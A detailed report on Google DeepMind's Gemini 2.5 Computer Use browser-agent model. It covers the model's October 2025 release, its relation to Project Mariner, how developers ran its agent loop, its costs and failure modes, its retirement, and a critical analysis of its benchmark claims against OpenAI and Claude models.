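# Gemini 2.5 Computer Use: Google DeepMind's browser-operating model of October 2025

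## What the model was, its link to Project Mariner, and its retirement

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was an AI model for operating web browsers. A program sent it a task and a screenshot, and the model returned the next click, keystroke or scroll. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it to developers on 7 October 2025 as a specialised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship general-purpose model at the time. Google retired it a little under ten months later. By then, the company had closed Project Mariner, an experimental browser agent for consumers that had run on versions of the same model, and had started building the same ability into its mainstream Gemini models.

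### Computer use and why people want it

Computer use means an AI model operating software by clicking, typing and scrolling on screen instead of through a programming interface. BGR, in *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Is An AI Model*, treated the phrase as an industry term that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all adopted by October 2025.

An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands that one piece of software accepts from another. If a hotel's booking system has one, a program can reserve a room by sending the dates and the guest's name as structured data instead of clicking through a web page. This is usually faster, and a redesign of the hotel's website need not break it. But plenty of software has no API, or has one that the person who needs it can't access. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), gives filling in and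 submitting forms as an example of a task done through the page itself. It also mentions drop-down menus, filters and pages behind a login, which people handle easily but conventional scripts handle badly.

In one launch demonstration, the prompt asked the model to open a pet-care sign-up site, get the details of any pet living in California, and add each one as a guest in a spa's customer database on a different site. The model then had to book a follow-up visit with a named specialist on 10 October, any time after 8am, and give the owner's requested treatment as the reason. A programmer could write a script to do this, but would first have to study both sites, and the script would work only for those two. Google suggests similar uses in its developer guide: repetitive data entry, automated testing of web applications, and collecting prices and reviews from online shops before a purchase.

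Anthropic and OpenAI had already released models that could operate a browser. Anthropic had offered a computer use tool since October 2024, which let developers have Claude operate a whole desktop as well as a browser. OpenAI launched Operator, a browser agent powered by its Computer-Using Agent model, in January 2025. Beebom's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5 Computer Use That Clicks, Types, and Scrolls* reported that the new model outperformed OpenAI's agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on key benchmarks, a claim that needs closer examination later in this report.

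### The October 2025 release

At its I/O developer conference in May 2025, Google announced that it would bring computer use to the Gemini API, according to Neowin's launch report. Outside developers use this API to send requests to Google's models. Google released the model as a public preview in October, meaning that developers could build with it but Google had not yet declared it stable. They could access it through Google AI Studio, a web workbench for trying out models, or Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. Its name in the API was `gemini-2.5-computer-use-preview-10-2025`.

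Google DeepMind further trained the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to control interfaces. It said it was building on that model's visual understanding and reasoning. Pressing the right button takes both, since a model has to find the button in a picture and work out that it is the right one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) came out on the same day. A model card is a developer's account of a model's known limitations, the steps taken to address them, and the model's safety performance.

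Google DeepMind had optimised the model mainly for web browsers, a narrower range than the phrase "computer use" suggests. The company saw promise in its control of phone apps, but warned that it had not yet optimised the model for controlling a desktop operating system. Automating an expenses website was therefore within the model's intended range, but a developer who wanted to automate an accounting program installed on a PC had more reason to look at Anthropic's tool.

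The model only proposed actions. Each developer had to supply a client, a program that carried out those actions in a real browser and sent back a new screenshot after each one. BGR wrote that the release wasn't quite an answer to ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's consumer product, which came with its own virtual computer.

### Project Mariner

Google's counterpart to that kind of product was Project Mariner, and reports often conflate the two. Google first showed Mariner in December 2024 as a research prototype built on Gemini 2.0. It was a Chrome extension that a small group of testers could try. In May 2025 Google released a version to subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan. By then Mariner ran its browsers on Google's cloud machines, so it could work on up to ten tasks at once while the subscriber did something else.

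So Mariner was a consumer product, with an interface and a browser included. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was a model for developers, who had to build those parts themselves. The connection between them rests on one sentence in the launch announcement, in which Google DeepMind wrote that "versions of this model" had been powering Project Mariner, the Firebase Testing Agent and some agentic features of AI Mode in Search. (Firebase is Google's platform for building apps, and its testing agent tries them out automatically. AI Mode is the conversational form of Google Search.)

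The word "versions" suggests that, at some point before October 2025, Mariner ran on close relatives of the model that developers received, though not necessarily on the identical model. The first prototype cannot have used the identical model, because Google's changelog for the Gemini API shows the first Gemini 2.5 model appearing only in March 2025. Mariner's successes and failures are also not direct evidence of how the API model performs, since much of an agent's performance depends on the software around the model.

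Mariner did not last much longer. In March 2026, Wired reported that Google had moved staff off the project. The reported reasons had more to do with browser agents in general than with Mariner itself. Working from screenshots is slow and expensive because each step requires sending another image, waiting for the model to process it, and then waiting for the page to respond. Few people were using browser agents regularly. Coding agents, which act by writing programs and running commands, were also on the rise. They work mostly in text, which costs less to process than screenshots, and a single command can sometimes replace many clicks.

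Google shut Project Mariner down on 4 May 2026. In response to talk of a retreat, the company said the technology had moved into other products, including Gemini Agent in the Gemini app.

That answer holds up reasonably well, at least for the underlying capability. Google gave up the separate consumer product, but it kept adding computer use to new models after Wired's report and was still doing so in November 2026. The objection about cost is harder to dismiss because it applies to anyone who builds on screenshots. Developers calling the API model also had to process an image at every step, and moving the capability into a different product doesn't change that.

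The API model stayed available to developers for about twelve weeks after Mariner closed. Its retirement had more to do with the models Google had released in the meantime than with Mariner's closure.

### Successors and shutdown

On 29 January 2026, less than four months after the launch, Google added support for the computer use tool to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These were general-purpose models, so developers no longer needed a specialised one to control a screen. Google shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview on 9 March and redirected its model name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

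On 24 June, Google took the larger step of making computer use a built-in tool of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model released in May. The tool now worked on phones and desktops as well as in browsers, which removed the main restriction of the 2.5 model, and it had new safety settings. The change also put screen control in the same model as Google's other built-in tools, such as Search. Computer use was still in preview, although 3.5 Flash was a stable release.

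Google's account of this history contains a mistake. Announcing the June change in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the product manager Mateo Quiros (2026) wrote that the capability had been "previously only available" as the standalone 2.5 model. The January entry in Google's own changelog contradicts this. Excluding previews would not resolve the contradiction, because the 2.5 model was also a preview.

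There is also some evidence that people were using the January models. In *Future of Computer Use*, a thread on Google's developer forum from shortly before the June announcement, a self-described amateur called the 2.5 model "pretty outdated" and reported trying Gemini 3 Flash Preview instead, with frequent errors from overloaded servers and a success rate below 50%. One person's experience on unspecified tasks is little evidence of the newer model's quality, but it does show that the tool worked outside the 2.5 model before June and that a newer replacement was not necessarily dependable.

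Quiros said the built-in version delivered Google's best performance yet on computer use tasks. But The Next Web, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*, noted at the time that Google had published no updated scores comparing the built-in tool with the standalone model. Developers deciding whether to switch had to run the comparison themselves.

Switching also took some work because Google had changed the action names. The 2.5 model returned calls such as `click_at` or `type_text_at`, while the Gemini 3 models return `click` or `type`, along with a short statement of each action's purpose. For a time, the sample code in Google's guide accepted both sets of names, which would have let a developer run old and new models through one client.

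The 2.5 model reportedly shut down on 28 July 2026, though this date is less certain than the other dates here. It comes from *Gemini Docs*, an independent log by Tech Dev Notes of changes to Google's documentation. According to the log's entry for 1 October 2026, Google listed the model as having shut down on 28 July and told developers to move to Gemini 3.8 Flash or another Gemini 3 model with built-in computer use. Google's API changelog records the retirement of dozens of other models, but not this one.

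Google's guides to the tool are inconsistent about whether the model is still available. One English version still offered it as a "Legacy Preview", with sample code, but must date from after the reported shutdown because it recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released on 2 September. The Japanese version, *パソコンの使用*, no longer listed the 2.5 model as of 25 October. Google probably switched the model off in late July and then corrected its documentation piecemeal, since an old model name can easily remain in a guide, while a specific shutdown date is unlikely to be published by accident. However, the exact date, 28 July, is attributed to Google only at second hand.

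The retirement does not look unusual. Google often replaces preview models within months, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had lasted less than four. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from which Google DeepMind had built the Computer Use model, stayed available for longer. In early August, as Tech Dev Notes recorded, Google withdrew the shutdown dates it had set for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two smaller 2.5 models. On 18 September it restricted these models to developers who were already using them, but promised to keep serving them until further notice.

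Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash on 8 October 2026 and now redirects requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Neither version of the computer use guide lists 3.6 Flash as a supported model. Developers who had moved from the 2.5 model to 3.5 Flash in June were therefore due to move again by autumn.

In late October, Google listed four models for computer use in the Gemini API. It recommended Gemini 3.8 Flash for the task. Gemini 4 Argon was the most capable, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the low-cost option, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, one of the two models from January, remained on the list. Newer models on Google's cloud platform for businesses also support computer use. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list it among the features of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released on 12 November, and Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November. A variant of Neon for approved defensive cybersecurity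 work, released on 23 November, supports it too.

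## How a developer ran a browser task, and what early users found

The developer's client and the model worked through each task in a repeated cycle called the agent loop. The model proposed each action, and the client carried it out in the browser.

### The agent loop

The client began each cycle by sending the Gemini API a request with the `computer_use` tool switched on, along with the user's task, a screenshot and a history of recent actions. The model usually replied with a function call, a structured output that names an action and gives its arguments, and could add a sentence or two of explanation. In one example from the May 2026 version of Google's developer guide, *Computer Use*, the user wants highly rated smart fridges for under $4,000. The model first writes that it will type the query into the search bar in the centre of the page, then issues a `type_text_at` call with the bar's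 coordinates, the words to type and an instruction to press Enter.

The client still had to read the call and act on it before anything happened in the browser. In *Getting Started with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use*, the developer haren-bh reminded readers that they could ignore the suggested action and take their own.

After each action, Google's sample client waited up to five seconds for the page to load and one more for it to settle. It then sent the model a new screenshot, along with the current URL because the screenshot left out the address bar. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* explains that the model could also propose several actions in one turn if they were independent of each other. Filling in three boxes on the same form would be a typical case. The client then had to return a separate result for each action.

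The loop ended when the model finished the task, an error occurred, or a safety response or the user stopped it. For some actions, such as a purchase, the client had to ask the user first. The sample code treated the task as finished when the model's latest reply contained no function call. This is a weak test because a model can stop proposing actions before the work is done.

Developers also capped the number of turns. Google's sample stopped after five and Google Cloud's after ten, while haren-bh allowed 100 and had the client ignore errors and try again.

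### The actions and the coordinate grid

The model could propose 13 built-in actions:

| Action | What the client had to do |
|---|---|
| `open_web_browser` | Open the browser |
| `navigate` | Go to a given URL |
| `search` | Go to the search engine's home page, without running a search |
| `go_back`, `go_forward` | Move through the browser's history |
| `click_at` | Click a point on the page |
| `hover_at` | Hold the pointer over a point, for instance to reveal a sub-menu |
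| `type_text_at` | Click a point, clear the field, type some text and press Enter |
| `key_combination` | Press a key or a shortcut such as Control+C |
| `scroll_document` | Scroll the whole page up, down, left or right |
| `scroll_at` | Scroll one part of the page by a given amount |
| `drag_and_drop` | Drag something from one point to another |
| `wait_5_seconds` | Wait for content to load or an animation to finish |

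Developers had to write the code that carried out each action. Google's sample covered only three actions: opening the browser, clicking and typing. If the model proposed any other action, the sample client printed a warning for the developer and sent back a new screenshot with no error message, so the model would have received a picture of an unchanged page.

The sample client also handled the Enter key differently from Google's list of actions. According to the list, `type_text_at` pressed Enter unless the model turned that off, but the sample client pressed it only if the model explicitly turned that on. A developer who copied the code could have ended up with a client that typed searches without submitting them.

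A developer removed actions by naming them in a setting called `excluded_predefined_functions`. haren-bh removed `drag_and_drop` and `open_web_browser`, which is unnecessary when the client has already opened a browser. Removing `drag_and_drop` limited what the model could do on some sites. In another of Google DeepMind's launch demonstrations, for example, the model had to sort an art club's sticky notes into categories by dragging them across a board.

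Developers could also add actions by giving each a name, a description and a list of arguments. Google's example, which adapted the model to an Android phone, added `open_app`, `long_press_at` and `go_home`, and removed eight of the original 13 browser actions. Its instructions to the model were to scroll down before deciding that something wasn't available, and not to assume that completing a similar task was good enough. People tend to write instructions like these after seeing the mistakes they are meant to prevent.

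For actions aimed at a point, the model gave the position on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, numbered from 0 to 999 in each direction. The client converted this to pixels and rounded down:

- pixel x = grid x ÷ 1,000 × screen width
- pixel y = grid y ÷ 1,000 × screen height

On a screen of 1440 by 900 pixels, a click at x=450, y=120 therefore landed on pixel 648, 108. Because of the grid, developers didn't have to tell the model the screen size. Google recommended 1440 by 900 and warned that results might be worse at other sizes. At that size, one grid step is about a pixel and a half across and slightly less than a pixel down, which is fine enough for almost any button. So when a click missed, the model had probably misread the screenshot or the client had converted the coordinates incorrectly.

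### A browser task, turn by turn

In Google DeepMind's pet-spa demonstration, the model copies the details of Californian pets into a spa's database and books a visit. The sequence below uses this task to illustrate how these pieces fitted together. Its steps and coordinates are invented, except for one click that haren-bh recorded on the same spa site.

The client sends the task with a screenshot of a blank page. The model returns `navigate` with the address of the sign-up site, and the client loads it and sends back a screenshot of a list of pets. The list runs off the bottom of the screen, so the model returns `scroll_document` with the direction "down". The next screenshot shows a pet with a California address. The pet's details are now in the screenshots and text the model has received, so it doesn't need to copy them to a clipboard. It returns `navigate` again with the address of the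 spa's database.

The model now has to open the client list. In haren-bh's test, it returned `click_at` with x=807 and y=33 for the "Clients" button. Those coordinates scale to pixel (1549, 35), near the top right of the 1920 by 1080 browser window. In this example, another click at x=880, y=150 opens an empty form for a new guest.

The model can fill in the form with three `type_text_at` calls in one turn, for the pet's name, the owner's name and the address. It has to switch off the Enter key in each call, since pressing Enter in the first box might submit a mostly empty form. The client types the text and sends back the results. The model then checks the new screenshot and clicks "Save".

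Booking the visit takes another six calls: one to open the appointment form, three to choose the specialist, the date and a time after 8am, one to type the reason, and one to submit. The reason must match the treatment the owner requested on the first site, which the model last saw many screenshots earlier. Finally, the model returns a sentence confirming the booking, without a function call, and the client stops.

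This comes to 15 calls even though nothing went wrong. The five-turn limit in Google's sample would have stopped the run with an empty guest form on the screen.

### Where the browser ran, and what it cost

A developer could run the browser locally or rent one. Those who ran it locally usually used Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from code. For hosted browsers, Google supported Browserbase, a start-up that runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents.

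The local route had trouble with ordinary drop-down menus, which the operating system often draws outside the page that Playwright captures. Google's *computer use preview*, a ready-made client that developers could download, included a script that replaced these menus with ones drawn inside the page. Google admitted that the script didn't always work and recommended Browserbase instead. Google DeepMind had advertised the model as able to handle drop-down menus, and although the fault was in the set-up around the model, a developer would have seen the same failed task.

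The model accepted up to 128,000 tokens of input and could produce up to 64,000 tokens of output. (A token is a unit of text or image data, often a short word or part of one.) Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the largest possible input cost 16 cents. Google also listed higher prices for prompts above 200,000 tokens, but the model could not accept prompts that long.

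The cost of a task grew faster than its number of turns when the client resent the whole history each time. If each turn added 1,500 tokens of screenshot and text, 20 turns would use 315,000 input tokens in total and cost about 39 cents. Forty turns would use 1.23 million and cost about $1.54, almost four times as much. After about 85 turns, the history would no longer fit in the model's context window. The 1,500 figure is only an assumption, but the pattern holds for any client that keeps every screenshot, so developers had a reason to drop old ones.

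The Computer Use model's prices were nearly the same as those of the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, but VentureBeat pointed out that it lacked Gemini 2.5 Pro's free tier and context caching. Context caching is a discount on input that a program sends repeatedly, with prices starting from $0.31 per million tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would have suited an agent that resends its history at every step. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the model also couldn't create or edit files directly, so a developer who wanted the results in a spreadsheet had to write that part separately.

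### How runs went wrong

Google warned that the model could misread a page or a request and then click the wrong button or fill in the wrong form. Unexpected pop-ups, notifications and changes in layout could also confuse it, so Google advised starting each task from a known, clean state. In one sample instruction, Google told the model to hand over to the user if it got stuck in a loop.

These problems are common to web agents. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) classifies such agents' failures, with separate categories for repeating an action in the same state, clicking without effect, and moving back and forth between pages without progress. It also has a category for premature answers, where the agent reports a result before it has the evidence or confirmation it needs. A turn limit eventually stops a loop, but it doesn't help with a premature answer, because the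 client treats the model's final message as a sign of success.

VentureBeat's reporter briefly tested the model on Browserbase's website. It found Taylor Swift's official site and correctly summarised what the site was promoting. When asked to search Amazon for well-reviewed solar garden lights, it stalled and then displayed a message that the task was complete.

The software developer Simon Willison tried one of the same demo's suggested prompts, which asked for the day's most controversial post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use can solve Google's own CAPTCHAs* (2025), he reported that the model looked at only one thread, so it had no basis for calling that thread the most controversial. He was more impressed by how accurately it clicked, which he considered the biggest challenge for earlier models of this kind.

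Willison retracted the post containing that praise after learning that Browserbase's software, not Gemini, had solved the CAPTCHA, so the model had not done all the accurate clicking he thought he had watched. The log in his screenshot also shows the model missing when it tried to click "Skip". The loop then sent it a new screenshot, which let it notice the mistake, and it wrote that it seemed to have clicked the wrong coordinates.

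Programmers on Hacker News also reported problems with precision, according to *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, an automated summary of their discussion. In Google Sheets, the model often clicked the wrong cell and overwrote data. `type_text_at` may have made this worse because it cleared a field before typing by default, so a click one row too low could replace the contents of the neighbouring cell. The model also failed to interpret the coloured squares that show which letters are right in the word game Wordle.

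OpenAI's agent also struggled with Wordle. In *AGI Is Coming… Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle*, Shekkizhar and Cosentino (2025) ran it on the game several hundred times over a week of puzzles. The agent succeeded in 5.36% of runs, and its ability to recognise colours varied with the context.

Another complaint on Hacker News was that users of the demo couldn't give the model new directions mid-task. This was a limitation of the demo, since a developer's own client had control between turns and could have paused to take a message from the user.

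### What Google's early testers reported

The companies in Google's early access programme gave a much more favourable account, in figures relayed by VentureBeat. Google's payments platform team said the model rescued more than 60% of its failed software tests. Autotab, which makes AI agents, reported an improvement of up to 18% on its hardest evaluations. Poke.com, an AI assistant company, said the model was often 50% faster than competing products.

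Google chose the testers, and one of the three was a Google team. The figures are also hard to interpret, because "up to 18%" describes the best case and "often 50% faster" leaves out how often and on which tasks.

The payments team's 60% figure is the most informative because it describes a specific job. It is the share of failed tests that the model rescued, not its success rate across all tasks. An unreliable model can still be useful for this job because an unsuccessful rescue leaves the engineers roughly where they started, whereas an agent that books the wrong appointment for a customer makes things worse. According to Google DeepMind, teams at Google were already using the model in production for this kind of interface testing at launch.

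### The argument over screenshots

Wissam Benhaddad, a data science consultant, did not think the approach was ready for production. According to InfoQ's *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model* (2025), he called current implementations "extremely slow" and said developers could often replace them with API calls or direct integrations between apps. Google DeepMind's launch videos ran at three times normal speed.

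Some Hacker News users wanted the model to rely on accessibility data, the description of buttons and text that an operating system provides for screen readers, and to use screenshots only as a last resort. With accessibility data, a model can pick a button from a list instead of estimating its position in a picture.

Experiments with another model support this. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built around Salesforce's business software, found that computer-use agents persistently struggled to locate the right point on the screen. When Claude Sonnet 4 used browser-use, a tool that gives a model the elements of a page, it only had to select an element's ID. *SCUBA* also describes an agent that failed to click an "Add" button and then lost track of its progress. Its history contained its past actions but only the latest screenshot, so dropping old screenshots to save money also carries a risk.

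A model that works from screenshots can operate software that has no API. It can also still find a button after a redesign if the button looks roughly the same, whereas conventional automation scripts find the button by its label in the page's code and break when that label changes. But Google Sheets has an API, and a program that writes to a cell by name can't write to the cell below by accident. Benhaddad's objection is hard to answer in cases like that, and much weaker for an old booking system with no API.

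## How far the benchmark claims hold

At launch, Google DeepMind claimed that the model beat the leading alternatives on several web and phone benchmarks, with lower latency. The accuracy claim comes from a table in Google's model card. The table combines Google's own tests, scores rivals had already published, and tests by Browserbase, the start-up whose cloud browsers Google supported.

| Benchmark | Who measured it | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
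|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Official leaderboard | 69.0% | 61.3% (Operator) | – | – |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | 65.7% | 44.3% | 61.0% | 55.0% |
| WebVoyager | "Official leaderboard" | 88.9% | 87.0% | – | – |
| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 79.9% | 61.0% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Google DeepMind | 69.7% | No access to the model | 62.1% | 56.0% |
| OSWorld | Each developer, for its own model | Not supported | 38.1% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

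Gemini came first in every row where it has a score. It clearly beat the OpenAI model that developers could call through an API, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web was small enough to be due to chance, and the web and phone scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 look too low.

### How the tests worked

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. One example, from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team which created the benchmark, rates a task as easy if a person needs up to five steps to complete it and hard if they need eleven or more.

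Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes how the company produced its own scores. The model got one attempt at each task. Three people independently judged whether each run had succeeded, the majority verdict counted, and the benchmark's organisers validated the results. The benchmark's rules require an agent to start from the specified site, because a different site might make the task easier or harder, so Google switched off the model's `search` and `navigate` actions. Operator's 61.3% came from the paper that introduced the benchmark about six months earlier, so the two agents were tested on different versions of the same live websites.

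WebVoyager originally had 643 tasks on 15 live sites. Google moved expired dates into the future and dropped the tasks that were still impossible, leaving 559. AndroidWorld ran on emulated Pixel 6 phones, and the models saw only screenshots. OSWorld tests control of a full desktop.

Browserbase ran all four models in the same harness, meaning the software, prompts, step limits and browser set-up used to run a benchmark. It allowed 50 steps per task on Online-Mind2Web and 75 on WebVoyager, and people judged the results. Because every model worked under the same limits, Browserbase's rows are the fairest comparison in the table.

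### WebVoyager and the hotel in Chennai

The model card's "Official leaderboard" label for the first WebVoyager row is misleading, because Google's methods document describes its score as self-reported, and OpenAI had also reported its own 87.0%.

Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* shows why such scores are hard to compare. In one WebVoyager task, the agent must find the hotel in Chennai with the highest review score and free cancellation for the night of 20 December 2023. By 2025 that date had passed, so no agent could complete the task. A tester could delete the task, change its date, or keep it and count a failure, and the same agent would get a different score each way. Google DeepMind acknowledged the problem too.

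Browserbase seems to have kept every task. It published 3,772 human-checked runs, which equals four models times 943 tasks (300 from Online-Mind2Web and all 643 from WebVoyager). Gemini's 79.9% on WebVoyager fits 514 successes out of 643, but no whole number of successes out of 559 rounds to 79.9%.

The difference in task lists explains much of the drop in Gemini's score from 88.9% in Google's test to 79.9% in Browserbase's. On Google's shorter list of 559 tasks, 88.9% means 497 successes. If the 84 deleted tasks had all counted as failures, the score would have been 497 out of 643, or 77.3%. The model may have performed just as well in Browserbase's test as in Google's.

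The same explanation can't account for all of OpenAI's fall from 87.0% to 61.0%. Even if OpenAI had originally left out 84 tasks and its model then failed all of them, the score would have dropped only to about 76%. The remaining 15 points must come from something else, such as the harness, stricter judging, or differences between OpenAI's own set-up and the model it offered through its API.

Later tests fit this pattern. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and rewrote it as 535 tasks with fixed websites and dates that update automatically. Operator scored 68.6% overall, ranging from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Most of the team worked for Emergence AI, which has its own web agent, but their figure for OpenAI is still higher than Browserbase's.

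Gemini's score held up much better. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, tested the model and got 88.6%, almost exactly Google's own figure. They also deleted impossible tasks, allowed up to 100 steps, and averaged several runs. For OpenAI's model they quoted 70.9% from an earlier paper. A language model judged the runs, which is a weakness because Akkil and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic judges of WebVoyager disagreed with people 20–40% of the time. Still, the outside scores for Google's and OpenAI's models were nearly 18 points apart, while the companies' own scores differed by two.

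### Was it better than Claude?

In Browserbase's Online-Mind2Web runs, Gemini beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.7 points, or 14 tasks out of 300. A different set of 300 tasks would have given somewhat different scores. Treating the two models' results as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use succeeded on 65.7% of tasks and Sonnet 4 on 61.0%. With 300 tasks per model, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about 7.7 points, so the 4.7-point lead over Sonnet 4 is well within it. The leads over Sonnet 4.5 (10.7 points) and OpenAI's model (21.4 points) are larger than that margin.

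Every model attempted the same tasks, so the samples weren't independent, and comparing the models task by task could shrink the margin of error. But a 14-task lead would be statistically significant only if the two models had different results on no more than about 50 of the 300 tasks. Anyone could check this using Browserbase's published runs.

Gemini's lead is clearer on WebVoyager, where it beat Sonnet 4 by 10.5 points and Sonnet 4.5 by 8.5. The benchmark has 643 tasks, so the margin of error is under five points. AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, and Gemini's 7.6-point lead over Sonnet 4 there could again be due to chance in a single run.

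Differences between harnesses add at least as much uncertainty as sampling error. Claude Sonnet 4's scores on Online-Mind2Web range from about 37% to 68%. In Princeton's runs, listed on *Online Mind2Web*, it scored between 36.7% and 40.0%, depending on the set-up. Browserbase measured 61.0%. *M$^2$* (2026), a paper on giving web agents better memory, reports 67.7% for the model's computer-use version without the added memory, on the 291 tasks that were still accessible. The 67.7% figure is higher than Browserbase's score for Gemini.

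Step limits also affect scores. According to *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 completed 58.1% of tasks on a corrected version of OSWorld with a limit of 50 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100. That 4.8-point difference is about as large as Gemini's lead over Sonnet 4. Browserbase set a limit of 50 steps on Online-Mind2Web.

Sonnet 4.5's scores are the strangest part of Google's table. The newer Claude model trailed Sonnet 4 by about six points on both Online-Mind2Web and AndroidWorld but beat it by 19 on OSWorld. It may have become better at desktops and worse at websites and phones, and either six-point drop could be chance. The test set-ups may also have suited it badly.

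The AndroidWorld setup offers one possible explanation. Google removed the browser actions that don't work on a phone from Gemini's list, but left 11 unusable tools in Claude's and added a line to the prompt asking it not to use them. Claude could therefore waste a step on a tool that Gemini didn't have. Both Claude models had this disadvantage, so it doesn't explain why the newer one did worse.

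The OSWorld gap is also uncertain, because the scores may come from different versions of the test. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, fixed more than 300 issues in the benchmark when it released OSWorld-Verified in mid-2025.

Yutori, which sells a competing web agent, reran both Claude models on Online-Mind2Web. Its *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reports 59.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 47.7% for Sonnet 4, the opposite order from Browserbase's results. Yutori also asked people to compare its agent's results with those of other models on real web-monitoring jobs. They preferred Yutori's agent 79.4% of the time against Gemini, but only 53.4% of the time against Sonnet 4.5. Yutori had a reason to favor its own agent, but much less reason to favor one competitor over another. It concluded that earlier benchmark tests had probably underrated Sonnet 4.5.

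### When the judge is a model

Yutori's Claude scores came from WebJudge, the benchmark's automatic judge, which uses a language model to decide whether a run succeeded. OSU NLP Group reports that WebJudge agrees with human judges 85.7% of the time and that its overall success rates differ from theirs by only 3.8 points on average.

The gap between human and automatic scores was much larger for Gemini. It scored 69.0% with human judges and 57.3% with WebJudge, the automatic judge. Operator fell only from 61.3% to 58.3%, so Gemini loses its lead under WebJudge, and Sonnet 4.5 scores slightly higher than both.

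Human and automatic scores for Gemini differed only on the longer tasks. In the human-judged ranking published by Careerflow, Gemini scored 77.1% on easy tasks, 71.3% on medium ones and 55.4% on hard ones. *Avenir-Web* (2026) reports automatic scores of 77.1%, 55.2% and 45.9%, so the gap on medium tasks was 16 points.

Human judgement is generally the better standard, and three people looked at every run. But Google gathered those judgements itself, although the organisers then validated them. The 7.7-point lead over Operator was also only just outside the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that Google's model was better than OpenAI's finished product. The much larger gap in Browserbase's runs is good evidence that Google's model was better than the one OpenAI sold to developers.

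### Was it faster?

Google DeepMind supported its speed claim with a chart of accuracy against latency on Browserbase's Online-Mind2Web harness. The chart shows Gemini at roughly 225 seconds and above 70% accuracy, the lowest latency and highest accuracy in the group. But the model card lists 65.7% accuracy for the same benchmark and harness.

Google didn't explain the mismatch. Browserbase did more than 200 experiment runs over a couple of months, so the chart and the table may come from different runs. Using 65.7% would leave Gemini in first place, but with a much smaller lead over Sonnet 4. The 225-second time would not change unless it also came from a different run.

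Yutori measured the time per step instead of per task. Its ratios imply that Gemini took about a third longer per step than Sonnet 4 and about a fifth less time than Sonnet 4.5. A model with slower steps can still finish a task first if it needs fewer of them, so these results don't contradict Google. But only Browserbase's measurements support the claim that Gemini is faster than Sonnet 4.

A later comparison on the website of Stagehand, Browserbase's open-source framework for browser agents, supports Gemini's advantage over Sonnet 4.5 in speed and cost, but not in accuracy. In the version dated June 2026, Gemini averaged 161 seconds per task against 215 for Sonnet 4.5, and cost about 8 cents against 57. Its accuracy was 42.9% against Sonnet 4.5's 59.5%, reversing the earlier ranking. Those percentages are consistent with a test of only 42 tasks, where even a 17-point gap could be chance,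 and the page doesn't name the benchmark. The evidence is therefore weak, although it comes from Browserbase, whose earlier runs had put Gemini well ahead.

### Browserbase's stake in the result

Browserbase was not a neutral tester, because it had partnered with Google DeepMind to help train, evaluate and deploy the model. It announced the results as a joint success. Browserbase also sells evaluations to AI developers, and its *Evaluate your computer use models on trusted benchmarks* presents the Google DeepMind work as an example of what customers get.

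Browserbase's role in training the model matters more than the sales pitch. A model that has practised in Browserbase's browsers may have learned their quirks, such as how quickly pages load or how often sites block them. Testing all four models under identical conditions would not remove that advantage. With more than 200 runs to choose from, a company can also pick a flattering one without faking anything.

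Browserbase published traces and scores for all 3,772 runs, including the failures, along with the software to repeat them, which makes invented or badly misjudged results easy to expose. But only tests in other browsers can show whether the model does better in Browserbase's. The Allen Institute's test doesn't settle this, because Gupta and colleagues also used Browserbase's browsers.

### Other independent tests

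Gupta and colleagues also tried Gemini on two newer sets of web tasks. It scored 62.0% on DeepShop, which covers shopping, and 63.0% on WebTailBench. They quote 24.7% and 25.7% for OpenAI's computer-use model. GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, was a stronger rival. Working from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links, it beat Gemini on WebVoyager, with 90.6%, but trailed it on DeepShop, with 49.1%. Developers therefore already had a general-purpose model that came close to Google's specialised one when given help finding things on the page.

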